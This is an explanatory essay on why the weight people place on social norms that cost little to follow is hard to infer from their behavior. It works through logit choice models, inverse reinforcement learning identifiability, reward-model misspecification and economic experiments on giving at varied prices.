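# Why norms that cost little to follow are hard for an AI to learn from behavior

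## What can be learned about a norm by watching people?

Social norms are a group's shared standards for which actions are acceptable, and members enforce them through their reactions to one another. They cover serious matters such as theft and minor ones such as how close to stand while talking. Many are unwritten, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020), people, especially children, learn much of what they need to know about them without being deliberately taught. AI researchers have tried to build systems that similarly infer norms from what people do. But when a norm takes little effort or sacrifice to follow, people who barely care about it follow it along with those who care deeply, so an observer has little to tell them apart by.

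*Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (Tan and Ong, 2019) describes a newcomer entering a cafeteria in a foreign country. The room has a handful of diners and a tray rack at the far end, but no sign explaining what to do with the trays. One diner walks the length of the room and puts her tray on the rack. She may enjoy returning trays, but it is more likely that there is a norm. A second diner leaves his tray on the table and heads for the door, and a third goes up to him and scolds him loudly. Each event should change what the newcomer believes about the norm for trays. When Tan and Ong presented a similar scene to experimental participants, the participants' beliefs changed much as one would expect.

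The newcomer has four things to find out. The first is whether a norm exists at all, since the walk to the rack could be a personal habit. The second is what the norm requires, such as whether the cutlery goes in a separate bin and whether children and staff have to follow it too. The third is the norm's weight, meaning how much people here care about it, for example whether they would still return their trays if the rack were up a flight of stairs. The fourth is when the norm gives way to other aims. Nobody expects a diner to return a tray during a fire alarm or while helping someone who has fainted.

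It can be hard to tell from people's behavior that a norm exists at all. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2019), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, imagine an AI system that has to learn arrow-making by watching the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part over a grill and keep the finished arrows warm. Much of this work does nothing for the hunt. Ethnographers counted 402 arrows carried on nine foraging trips, of which the men used nine. If the system looked only for what makes an arrow work, it would leave out the smoking and the dark feathers, and so break rules that the Awá regard as moral. It could follow those rules by copying everything the men do, but it would not have learned that they were rules.

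### Copying an act and knowing what it is worth

People can copy a norm if they know only what it requires. A newcomer who carries their tray to the rack after every meal will pass for a local, and may do so for years without knowing how much the locals care about it.

The difference between copying a norm and understanding it becomes apparent when following the norm takes more or less effort than usual. If the cafeteria moves its rack to another floor, or the newcomer is holding a sick child and the last bus leaves in three minutes, no diner has demonstrated what to do. Someone who has only copied the diners can only carry on as before or guess, but someone who knows how important the norm is, and which aims override it, can work out an answer. An AI system that acts for people will meet such cases often, because following a norm takes different amounts of time and effort for it than for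 them. A robot that never tires gives up very little by walking to the rack, while a scheduling assistant's small courtesy to one person may use up an hour of someone else's day.

The *compliance cost*, written *c*, is what a person gives up by following the norm. It is measured against a *norm-blind baseline*, which is what someone with the same goals would do if the norm did not exist. In the cafeteria, the baseline is to leave the tray and go, and *c* is the time and effort of the detour to the rack. If the rack is beside the exit, *c* is close to zero, and for a diner who likes the walk, it is negative. For an Awá hunter, the baseline would be a smaller stock of plainer arrows, so *c* includes the extra hours spent making arrows.

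The *norm weight*, written *w*, is how much a person cares about following the norm, in the same units as the cost *c*. A diner who would walk for up to two minutes to return a tray, and no longer, has a weight of two minutes. When nothing else bears on the choice, people comply if *w* is greater than *c*. The weight doesn't determine every case, because some exceptions are part of the norm itself. If a diner on crutches leaves her tray behind, that doesn't show that she gives the norm a low weight, because the norm doesn't apply to her.

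The weight *w* is a total of motives that one might want to separate. *Estimating Social Norm Complementarities* (2026), an economic model of how people choose among norms, splits the benefit of compliance into a person's own valuation of the norm and a social payoff that varies with how many others comply. The diner who crosses the room may think littered tables are wrong or may dread the scolding, but her walk is the same either way.

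How much a norm costs to follow depends on the norm and the situation. *Social Norm Diffusion in Societies* (2026), which models how norms spread, counts greetings and fashion among the norms that cost little, and protest and generosity among those that cost more. It adds that the social context matters as well as the content. Greeting someone in a village street takes a second, but it is harder in the middle of a quarrel with them. A norm that "costs little" is therefore one that costs little in the situations where people are usually seen following it. An AI may still be able to learn about such a norm from other situations, where following it costs more.

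### How an observer gets from choices to values

A *demonstration* is a recorded piece of behavior from which a system learns, such as a film of someone clearing a table, a log of a driver's steering, or a written answer to a question. The simplest way to use demonstrations is behavioral cloning, in which the system learns to produce the action the demonstrator took in each situation. The copyist in the cafeteria example learns this way. Cloning doesn't require a theory of why people act as they do, and it can work very well as long as the situations stay familiar.

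*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) tries to infer the values behind an agent's behavior, assuming the agent acts roughly in line with them. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, and searches for behavior that scores well. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave an early statement of the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), and The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes their argument for it, that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". In *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng modeled the reward as a weighted sum of known features, because in a task like driving it is hard to specify how to trade off speed, safety and other features. In such a sum, a norm's weight is the coefficient on a feature such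 as "returned the tray".

Many reward functions fit the same behavior. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every action optimal, so it fits whatever people do. A quantity is *identifiable* if enough data of a given kind would determine it. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that for most common kinds of data, the reward is only partly identifiable, however much data there is. This is often harmless. If the same action is best under every reward that fits the behavior, it doesn't matter which reward the system picks, and in an unchanged cafeteria, using the rack is best under all of them. But knowing the weight was supposed to help when the environment changes, and Skalse and colleagues also prove that a reward that fits the old behavior perfectly can assign any value to actions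 whose consequences have since changed. Their proof lets rewards depend on the state an action leads to, and a narrower class of rewards would leave less room for error.

People are also inconsistent. The diner who usually returns her tray will leave it now and then for no reason anyone could name. The *logit choice model*, or Boltzmann rationality, allows for this by having people choose the better option more often the larger its advantage. As Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, set it out, a person sees the value *r* of each option with some random noise added, and picks whichever looks better at that moment. If the noise has a particular bell-like shape (the Gumbel distribution), the chance of choosing A over B is

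P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

When two options have equal value, a person is equally likely to choose either, and as the gap in value grows, the choice of the higher-valued option approaches certainty. For the choice between following a norm and ignoring it, the gap is *w* − *c*, measured relative to the size of the noise.

An observer can learn more from a person whose choices are noisy than from one who is perfectly consistent. Someone who always returns her tray reveals only that she prefers returning it to leaving it. How strongly she prefers it can be inferred from how often she slips, if she sometimes does. Skalse and colleagues draw this contrast for people who compare whole courses of action, provided that the noise has the assumed form and there is enough data to measure each frequency exactly. They add that human demonstrators are rarely either perfectly optimal or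 exactly Boltzmann-rational.

In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson introduced *revealed preference*, a method of inferring what people want from what they choose at given prices. In its simplest form, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, a person who picks X when Y was also available is taken to consider X at least as good as Y. This ranks the options but doesn't show how strongly the person prefers one to another. Measuring that takes a further procedure, such as offering people gambles. The entry also gives an example in which a norm makes this method give contradictory results. Erna, a dinner guest, can take the last apple in the fruit basket or nothing, and she politely takes nothing. If there had also been an orange, she would have taken the apple. An observer who doesn't know the norm against taking the last piece of fruit will conclude that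 Erna prefers nothing to an apple and also an apple to nothing, but someone who knows it will see that taking the apple means something different when it is the last piece.

### The same formula in language models

Language models learn partly from demonstrations and partly from ratings. Zeng and colleagues illustrate both with a question about how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The demonstration advises the student to write politely and gives a sample email with an apology and a new date. The rating data pair this advice with a curt alternative, which tells the student to plead a lack of time and let the professor deal with it, and mark the polite advice as better. Fine-tuning on demonstrations is close to behavioral cloning. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) point out in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* that this fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce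 expert answers without recovering an explicit objective.

Their own method infers a reward from the demonstrations, based on eight features of a response, such as helpfulness and length. After fine-tuning on 4,000 demonstrations, a small model beat its original version in 79.0 percent of decided comparisons. Further training on the inferred reward raised this to 85.8 percent, so the demonstrations contained information that fine-tuning had not used. But another AI model wrote the demonstrations, and none of the eight features was a social norm, so the result does not show whether anyone could infer a norm's weight from such data.

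Ratings are the more common source. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes preference data as the most widely used kind of subjective feedback, mainly because it is practical to collect at scale. Developers use it to train a *reward model*, which scores an AI's outputs to guide further training. They usually assume that raters choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, which is another name for the logit formula above. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, accordingly describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that practice often violates the Bradley-Terry model's assumptions, including that a single number captures each response's merit and that it makes no difference who the rater is.

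The problem with norms that take little effort to follow therefore affects language models too, and in one respect it is worse for them. The diner at least gives up a walk, while a rater gives up nothing by marking the polite answer as better. If the two answers differ only in manners, the rater's choice doesn't show how much accuracy or brevity they would trade for politeness. Raters then agree almost unanimously, and the formula estimates the strength of a preference poorly from such agreement. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) gives a numerical example with abstract options. Let B be a rude reply, and let A and C be two acceptable ones. Raters prefer A to B 99 percent of the time and C to B 98 percent of the time. Two trained models can both come within about one percentage point of the first figure and still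 make very different predictions about A against C. A model that puts that figure at 98.01 percent predicts an even split, while one that puts it at 99.99 percent predicts that A wins more than 95 percent of the time.

### The claim to test

The less a norm costs to follow, the less we learn about its weight from seeing someone follow it. Without noise, a person who complies at cost *c* shows that *w* is greater than *c*, but not by how much. A diner who carries her tray across a large room shows that the norm is worth at least that walk to her. If the rack is beside the door, she shows almost nothing, and watching a thousand diners do the same adds little. The claim applies only to compliance, since someone who won't take even one step to the rack shows that the norm means very little to him.

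The evidence may or may not support the stronger claim that low-cost norms are the *hardest* to learn from behavior. Weight is one of four things to learn, and low cost could make another of them easier, because when nearly everyone complies, the newcomer sees what the norm requires many times a day. Costly norms can also be hard to learn, since people break them more often and an observer may take widespread violation as a sign that no norm exists. Observers can also learn from behavior other than compliance. The diner who scolded the man at the door had no tray to return, but the scolding may have given the newcomer a better idea of what trays mean in that country than watching everyone who walked to the rack.

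## How much does one act of compliance reveal?

The logit choice model can put a number on how much an observer learns from a single returned tray. If *w* is the weight of the norm and *c* the cost of following it, the chance that a person complies is

P(comply) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(w − c)))

The new letter, *b*, measures how consistently people choose. At *b* = 0 they choose at random, and as *b* grows they pick the better option more and more reliably. In what follows, weight and cost are in minutes of a diner's time, and *b* is 1 unless another value is given. A diner for whom returning the tray is worth one minute more than it costs then returns it 73 percent of the time, and if it is worth three minutes more, 95 percent of the time. (Test designers use the same formula, which they call the Rasch model, to infer ability from right and wrong answers.)

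The observer sees whether the diner complied and wants to know *w*. Write *p* for P(comply). If she complies, a slightly higher *w* would have made her choice more probable, and the logarithm of that probability rises with *w* at the rate *b*(1 − *p*). If she doesn't comply, the logarithm falls at the rate *bp*. Squaring both rates, and averaging them according to how often each outcome occurs, gives

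p · b²(1 − p)² + (1 − p) · b²p² = b²p(1 − p)

Statisticians call this quantity the Fisher information that one choice carries about *w*. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) derives the same expression for a person comparing two AI outputs. The information is largest when *p* is one half, which happens when the cost equals the weight. An observer therefore learns most from a diner who is equally likely to follow the norm or break it.

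For a diner with a weight of 5, a choice at a cost of 5 carries 0.25 units of information. At a cost of 0 she complies 99.3 percent of the time, and a choice carries 0.0066 units, about 38 times less. To estimate her weight with a standard error of half a minute, an observer would need about 16 choices at a cost of 5, but about 600 at a cost of 0. Raising the cost above 5 makes each choice less informative again. At a cost of 10 she almost always refuses, and a choice carries as little information as at 0.

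| Cost *c* | Compliance if *w* = 2 | Compliance if *w* = 5 | Information per choice if *w* = 5 | Compliant acts in a row that favor *w* = 5 over *w* = 2 by 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 99.9% | 99.995% | 0.00005 | about 3,460 |
| 0 | 88% | 99% | 0.0066 | 25 |
| 2 | 50% | 95% | 0.045 | 5 |
| 4 | 12% | 73% | 0.197 | 2 |
| 5 | 5% | 50% | 0.25 | 2 |

A person's choices can become more or less informative as the person becomes more consistent, depending on the cost of complying. If *b* doubles to 2, a choice at a cost of 5 carries four times as much information as before, because the diner switches more sharply from complying to refusing as the cost rises. But a choice at a cost of 0 carries only about 1/37 as much as before, because the diner now hardly ever fails to comply.

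### Three norms at low cost

Suppose first that the norm is important and the rack is beside the exit, so that *c* is 0. The observer thinks *w* is either 5 or 2 and starts with even odds. Each compliant act multiplies the odds in favor of 5 by the ratio of the two compliance rates, 0.993 to 0.881, or 1.13. The odds reach 20 to 1 only after 25 compliant acts in a row. If the rack is four minutes away, the ratio is 6.1, and two compliant acts are enough.

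A violation at a cost of 0 is far more informative than an act of compliance. It favors *w* = 2 over *w* = 5 by about 18 to 1, which offsets the evidence from 24 compliant acts. But a diner with a weight of 5 leaves her tray only about once in 150 meals, so an observer may wait a long time to see one.

The unbroken run also puts no upper limit on the weight. Every increase in *w* makes the run slightly more probable, so the best-fitting weight is infinite. The run can only rule out low weights. By the same standard of 20 to 1, measured against the best fit, 100 compliant acts at a cost of 0 rule out weights below 3.5 minutes, 1,000 rule out weights below 5.8, and 10,000 rule out weights below 8.1. Each tenfold increase in data raises that bound by only about 2.3 minutes. These figures assume that each act is a fresh decision. If someone decided years ago always to use the rack and has not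 thought about it since, her trays provide much less evidence than their number suggests.

Telling a minor norm, with a weight of 0.2 (twelve seconds), from no norm at all takes about 600 choices on average when the cost is 0. Moving the rack would not help here, because the cost is already close to the weight and each choice carries nearly the maximum amount of information. So many choices are needed because people comply 55 percent of the time if the weight is 0.2 and 50 percent if it is 0, and those rates are hard to tell apart. The number needed is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the weight, so a weight of 0.4 takes about 150 choices. Greater consistency helps in the same way, because at a cost of 0 the compliance rate depends only on *b* times *w*. With *b* at 10, about nine choices would reveal a weight of 0.2.

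In the last case, following the norm also serves the diner's own interests. Suppose the rack is next to a free coffee machine, and getting there is worth five minutes to her regardless of the norm, so the cost is −5. Someone who cares nothing for the norm returns the tray 99.3 percent of the time, and someone with a weight of 5 does so 99.995 percent of the time. An observer would need to see about 450 compliant acts in a row for the evidence to favor a weight of 5 over a weight of 0 by 20 to 1. The observer could see a full rack every day for a year and still have little idea whether anyone would use it if the coffee machine were removed.

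Mistakes about weight can stay hidden until the effort of following a norm changes. Suppose two AI systems have watched people at the rack by the exit, and one has inferred a weight of 2 and the other a weight of 5. If they act on those weights as consistently as the diners do, the first returns trays 88 percent of the time and the second 99 percent. A developer who tests them briefly in the same cafeteria may well consider both satisfactory. If the rack is four minutes away, the first returns 12 percent of its trays and the second 73 percent.

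### When more data would not help

In all three cases the observer has too little data. An observer who knows *b* and *c* could learn *w* from unlimited choices, whether the cost is 0 or 5, because each weight implies a different compliance rate. The partial identifiability that Skalse and colleagues describe is a separate problem, because it remains even with unlimited data. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) attributes it to the model rather than to any particular estimator, so a better algorithm applied to the same data would not remove it.

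An observer who doesn't know *b* can only partly identify the weight *w* that a diner gives the tray norm. At a cost of 0, a compliance rate of 55 percent fits a weight of 0.2 with *b* at 1 and a weight of 2 with *b* at 0.1 equally well. In the second case, the diner cares ten times as much about trays but chooses ten times as erratically. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, makes the general point that rescaling the reward can be indistinguishable from changing the scale of the noise. Observing the same people at two known costs would separate *b* from *w* in this simple model, because *b* determines how steeply compliance falls as the cost rises.

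Habit causes an ambiguity that is harder to resolve. Xing's model adds a default, a tendency to pick one option regardless of its merits. If *b* is 1, a diner with a weight of 2 and no habit complies at the same rate, at every cost, as a diner with a weight of 0 whose habit of using the rack has a strength of 2. An observer cannot tell them apart by varying the cost without another way to measure the habit. Xing proves a similar result for comparisons between AI outputs, where choice frequencies alone cannot separate reward, attention and default.

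Behavior that unfolds over several steps is even harder to interpret. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider an agent that plans ahead and chooses with logit-like noise. The observer knows the agent's exact behavior, how the environment works, how noisy the agent is and how much it discounts the future. Even then, the observer can assign any long-run value to each situation, and exactly one reward function will yield those values and fit the behavior. With *n* situations and *k* possible actions in each, a reward function consists of *n* × *k* numbers. The behavior gives only *n* × (*k* − 1) independent numbers, because the action frequencies in each situation must add up to one, so *n* numbers remain free.

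Suppose that clearing a tray in the cafeteria takes two steps, picking it up and putting it on the rack. One reward function gives 5 points for racking the tray and nothing for picking it up. Another gives 5 for picking it up and nothing for racking it, and takes away 5 if the diner puts it down anywhere else. Leaving aside any discount for delay, every complete course of action earns the same total under both functions, so they predict the same behavior. Now suppose the cafeteria hires an attendant who takes trays out of diners' hands, and that handing over a tray earns nothing under either function. A robot with the first function would have no reason to pick up its tray, while a robot with the second would still pick it up because doing so earns 5 points.

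Other kinds of data can remove some of this ambiguity. Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can recover the reward, up to a constant, by seeing agents with the same reward behave under two different discount rates or in sufficiently different environments. But *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that behavior also leaves the reward undetermined in situations the agent never reaches. If following a norm has never required people to give anything up, the situations in which it would are all ones they haven't reached. An observer can assume that the norm's weight is the same in those situations, but the data can't test that assumption.

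A system still has to act when its data are ambiguous. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) call the set of all rewards that fit the feedback the "feasible set". They observe that most existing methods pick one of these rewards arbitrarily and treat it as the true one. They propose choosing the action with the smallest worst-case loss across the set.

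For example, suppose a system has only seen perfectly consistent diners return trays to a rack that is free to use. Any positive weight on the norm fits their behavior. The system must now decide whether to return a tray at a cost of 4. If it returns the tray and the norm weighs almost nothing, it wastes up to 4. If it leaves the tray and the norm weighs 10, it loses 6. A system that minimizes its worst possible loss will therefore comply if its developer assumes that no weight exceeds 10, but not if the developer assumes a limit of 7. The diners' behavior doesn't affect which limit the developer picks. Lazzati and Metelli's method makes this problem visible by reporting the size of the worst remaining loss, which they call the uninformativeness of the feedback. With a limit of 10, it is 4, the whole cost of complying.

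So far we have assumed that the observer knows how people turn values into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function and a planner that turns rewards into actions, and prove that for any behavior and any reward function, some planner would produce that behavior from that reward function. The diner at the rack may value clean tables and act sensibly, value nothing and carry trays by rote, or detest clean tables and always do the opposite of what she wants.

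Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out the odd ones, because the perverse explanation is about as simple as the sensible one and the rote explanation is simpler. Watching the person in more environments may not help either, since a strange enough planner fits those too. They conclude that the observer needs assumptions about what people want or how they err, and that these can't come from behavior alone. Their result is less alarming for anyone willing to make ordinary assumptions about people, such as that diners don't carry trays out of hatred for tidiness. But such assumptions are much less useful for telling whether a small courtesy is a habit or a conviction.

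### A wrong model of human error

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate the ambiguity of the data from errors in the observer's model of how people choose, and doubt that anyone can fully eliminate either outside very narrow domains. For norms, the cost of compliance affects how much harm a wrong model does. Suppose people's true consistency is *b*, but the observer assumes a different value, *b′*. With plenty of data at a single cost, the observer matches the compliance rate by inferring the weight

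w′ = c + (b / b′)(w − c)

The error in the inferred weight is proportional to the gap between the norm's true weight and the cost of following it. If an observer thinks people are twice as consistent as they are, and all the data come from cases where the cost is 0, the observer will infer a weight of 2.5 for a norm whose true weight is 5. The same mistake gives 4.5 at a cost of 4, and the correct weight of 5 at a cost of 5.

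With little data, overestimating people's consistency hurts inference about their rewards much more than underestimating it. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found this in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, where they simulated people giving demonstrations, comparisons and commands to stop in small grid worlds, and inferred their rewards with different assumed levels of consistency. A learner that expects few mistakes must treat each one as evidence about values, and Ghosal and colleagues prove that the likelihood of the true reward then falls exponentially as the assumed consistency rises.

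When returning a tray takes no effort, one forgotten tray favors *w* = 2 over *w* = 5 by about 18 to 1 if the observer assumes that *b* is 1. If the observer assumes that *b* is 2, the ratio is about 400 to 1, and it would take about 330 compliant acts to cancel it. Ghosal and colleagues recommend estimating *b* by asking people to pursue a goal that the researchers already know, and erring on the low side if that isn't possible. Their experiments used 20 pieces of feedback for this calibration. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) likewise notes that *b* can't be identified without a known reward to calibrate against.

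People also make mistakes that don't depend on the stakes, as when a diner leaves her tray because she is on the phone. The survey describes a model in which raters follow the logit formula 90 percent of the time and answer at random otherwise. Under such a model, even the most devoted diner returns only 95 percent of her trays. An observer might ignore the random choices and fit the plain logit formula to a large amount of data. If following the norm has a cost of 0, this observer will never infer a weight above about 2.9, however much people care. For a norm with a true weight of 5, the observer would infer 2.8 from choices at a cost of 0 and 4.9 from choices at a cost of 4.

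An observer who allows for slips avoids this bias but learns much less from violations. One forgotten tray at a free rack favors *w* = 2 over *w* = 5 by 2.8 to 1, compared with 18 to 1 when the observer doesn't allow for slips. Some IRL methods go further and discard actions that look like outliers. When a norm takes no effort to follow, the outliers are the violations, so these methods discard what had been the most informative part of the record.

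Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that when people choose from a continuous range of actions, a tiny error in the model of their behavior can produce an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. Their proof places the errors at exactly the actions the observer saw, which is unlikely in practice. They also show that the expected squared error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model if the log-probability of each choice curves downward fast enough as the reward parameters change. In the logit model this curvature is *b*²*p*(1 − *p*), the same quantity as the information in one choice. When nearly everyone complies, it is close to zero, so the guarantee is very weak.

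*Human irrationality* (2021) compares how much people's irrationality impairs inference with how much ignoring that irrationality does. In simulations with several kinds of irrational agents, wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality worsened inference by much more than its quality varied between kinds of irrationality when the observer modeled them correctly. An observer who knows how people are irrational can still learn from their irrational behavior.

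Steinhardt and Evans give an example in which a model treats evidence as noise. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last possible day. After six days, a model that treats her as rational apart from random noise assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she finishes it, the model attributes the whole sequence to noise and returns to roughly its initial estimate. A model that allows for procrastination never assigns a high probability to her not caring. An observer would have the same problem with someone who often means to write a thank-you note but puts it off.

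A fixed *b* causes a separate problem if people notice some things more readily than others. Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the options are close in value from those that are hard because the difference is easy to miss. Both give a nearly even split, and a standard reward model treats both as near-indifference. Many breaches of minor norms are easy to miss. If raters overlook a missing greeting, the model will give greetings almost no weight, even if the raters would have minded once someone pointed it out.

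Uneven attention can reverse a ranking. In one of Xing's examples, three options have true values of 2, 1 and 0, and a majority picks the better option in every pair. But the raters see the difference between the middle option and the worst one far more clearly than the other differences, so the fitted model ranks the middle option first.

Xing also looked for signs of uneven attention in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of language models. Circular patterns, in which A tends to beat B, B to beat C and C to beat A, were more common than chance would explain. No single score per model can reproduce such patterns. Uneven attention would produce them, but so could pooling votes from different people on different questions, as Xing acknowledges. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes adjusting *b* for each comparison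 and lowering it where cognitive biases are likely to distort people's judgment. This should reduce the damage from misleading ratings, though a lower *b* can't restore information the raters never supplied.

### Priors that round small weights down to zero

Many rewards can fit the same behavior, so IRL methods need a rule for choosing among them, and a common rule prefers simple ones. As The Gradient explains, Ng and Russell's early method penalizes the sum of the absolute sizes of the rewards, which leaves only a few situations with any reward. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir prove that when the expert's behavior is optimal and fully known, this method amounts to picking the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior. They recommend this prior, which has a sharp peak at zero, or a bell-shaped one for problems in which most rewards are negligible.

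The prior's sharp peak at zero makes minor norms slow to detect. Suppose the prior expects weights of about a tenth of a minute, and the observer takes the most probable weight as its estimate. If people give a norm a weight of 0.2, each choice they make at a cost of 0 pushes the estimate away from zero with an average force of 0.05, the amount by which their compliance rate exceeds one half. The prior pushes back with a total force of 10, so the typical estimate stays at exactly zero for roughly the first 200 choices. After 300 choices it is about 0.07, a third of the true weight. For a norm with a weight of 5, the typical estimate rises above zero after 21 choices.

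With a fixed prior, enough data will raise the estimate for the minor norm above zero. But developers often add a penalty to the average error per choice, and such a penalty grows in proportion to the amount of data. If it is above 0.05 per minute of weight, the estimate for this norm will typically stay at zero however many people the system observes.

The loss would hardly show up in a test of predictions. A model without the norm predicts 50 percent compliance where the true figure is 55. Steinhardt and Evans make the same point about someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach a goal on day 100. A model that assumes this person enjoys boring tasks predicts the right action on 99 of the 100 days but is quite wrong about what the person values.

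Part of the problem comes from reporting a single best guess. Ramachandran and Amir instead compute a probability distribution over rewards, and show that the policy with the lowest expected loss is optimal for the average reward under that distribution. A system that thinks the tray norm is equally likely to have a weight of 0.2 or 0 would therefore act as if the weight were 0.1. It would still return its tray when doing so took five seconds, whereas a system that estimated the weight as exactly zero would have no reason to.

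## What do economists learn from choices at different prices?

So far, the observer has had to rely on whatever costs people happened to face, but economists can set the cost in an experiment and watch how a person's choices change as it rises or falls. In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) measured how much people care about a stranger's payoff this way. Their results show that varying the price can reveal a lot, but that a higher price isn't always more informative.

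They first had to check whether people's choices at different prices reflect stable preferences. As in Samuelson's method, picking A when B was affordable ranks A above B, and a chain of such choices can rank A above Z even if the person never had to choose between those two. The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, requires that someone whose choices rank A above B, directly or through a chain, never picks B when they could have bought A and had money left over. The economist Hal Varian showed that, for simple budgets with fixed prices, choices satisfy GARP exactly when some well-behaved set of preferences could have produced them.

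Suppose a woman has 40 tokens to divide between herself and a stranger. On Monday, a token is worth 30 cents to her if she keeps it and 10 cents to the stranger if she passes it on. She passes 35, which leaves her with $1.50 and the stranger with $3.50. On Tuesday, a token is worth 10 cents to her and 30 cents to the stranger, and she passes only 4, which leaves her with $3.60 and the stranger with $1.20. On Monday she could have reached Tuesday's outcome with 16 tokens left over, and on Tuesday she could have reached Monday's outcome with 13 left over. No preferences of the usual kind would explain both choices.

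A single choice can't violate GARP, because there is no other choice for it to contradict. It also fits many preferences. In the standard dictator game, one person divides a sum with an anonymous stranger, and each dollar given costs the giver a dollar. Someone who keeps everything may care only about their own money, or only about the combined total, which at this price is the same however they divide it.

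### Giving at seven prices

Andreoni and Miller recruited 176 volunteers from economics courses. Each made eight decisions like the woman's, and the last 34 made three more. In each decision, they divided 40 to 100 tokens. A token was worth one to four points, and each point was worth ten cents. The *relative price of giving* is the number of points the giver loses for each point the other person gains, and it ranged from 0.25 to 4. The experimenters paid out one decision per subject, chosen at random.

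The table shows the average number of tokens people passed and the number that each of two kinds of giver would pass. An equal-splitter always gives both people the same payoff, and a total-maximizer makes the combined payoff as large as possible. A selfish person passes nothing at any price.

| Relative price of giving | Tokens to divide | Average passed | Equal-splitter passes | Total-maximizer passes |
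|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 * | 40 | 3.4 | 32 | 0 |
| 3 | 40 | 8.0 | 30 | 0 |
| 2 | 60 | 12.7 | 40 | 0 |
| 2 | 75 | 15.5 | 50 | 0 |
| 1 | 60 | 14.6 | 30 | any number |
| 1 * | 80 | 13.5 | 40 | any number |
| 1 | 100 | 23.0 | 50 | any number |
| 0.5 | 60 | 19.4 | 20 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 22.7 | 25 | 75 |
| 0.33 | 40 | 12.8 | 10 | 40 |
| 0.25 * | 40 | 14.8 | 8 | 40 |

\* Only the last 34 subjects made these decisions.

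The 34 people who saw the full range of prices gave away 37 percent of their tokens at the lowest price and 8.5 percent at the highest. Eighteen of the 176 subjects violated at least one of the consistency axioms, but for 15 of them, shrinking their budgets by 2 percent or less would have removed the contradiction. The axioms are easy to violate. When Andreoni and Miller simulated subjects who chose at random, 78 percent did so over eight decisions and 95 percent over eleven.

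Three simple rules fit 76 of the subjects exactly. Forty were perfectly selfish (23 percent of the sample), 25 always split equally (14 percent) and 11 maximized the total (6 percent). When Andreoni and Miller assigned everyone else to the nearest rule, the three groups' shares rose to 47, 30 and 22 percent.

### When a low price reveals more

The two 40-token budgets have prices of 3 and one third. At a price of 3, a token is worth three points to the person who keeps it, or one point to the other person if passed. The selfish person keeps all 40 and gets 120 points. The total-maximizer does the same, because passing a token would turn three points into one. The equal-splitter passes 30 tokens so that each person gets 30 points.

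At a price of one third, a kept token is worth one point and a passed token three. The selfish person still keeps all 40 tokens and now gets 40 points. The total-maximizer passes all 40, and the other person gets 120 points. The equal-splitter passes 10, and each person again gets 30 points.

An observer who saw only the expensive budget would therefore count the 11 total-maximizers as selfish, along with the 40 people who really were. The standard dictator game, where the price is 1, wouldn't have helped much either. In that game, six of the 11 kept everything, three split evenly, one kept the larger sum and split the smaller, and one gave everything away. All 11 choose alike only when the price isn't 1, and their shared choice differs from a selfish person's only when the price is below 1.

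A selfish person places no value on a dollar for the stranger, and a total-maximizer values it at a full dollar, so an observer can tell them apart only at a price between 0 and 1. As with the tray rack, an observer learns more from a higher cost only until the cost reaches the weights in question.

The price of giving also has to be low enough to reveal a small concern for the stranger. Most of Andreoni and Miller's subjects never saw a price below one third, and someone who keeps everything at that price has shown only that a dollar for the stranger is worth less than 33 cents to them. Andreoni and Miller acknowledge that people they classed as perfectly selfish might respond to a wider range of prices. Always choosing selfishly therefore shows only that the weight is below some limit, just as always returning a tray shows only that the weight is above one.

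Eight or eleven decisions are too few to learn much about one individual, so Andreoni and Miller pooled people who chose similarly. In *Individual Preferences for Giving*, Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2005) had 76 students make 50 decisions each at randomly drawn prices. Twenty students were perfectly selfish, two maximized the total and two split almost equally. These 24 made up 32 percent of the group, compared with 43 percent in the earlier experiment, perhaps because more prices give people more chances to depart from a simple rule. With 50 decisions per person, Fisman and colleagues could estimate each person's preferences separately and use them to forecast choices at prices the person hadn't faced.

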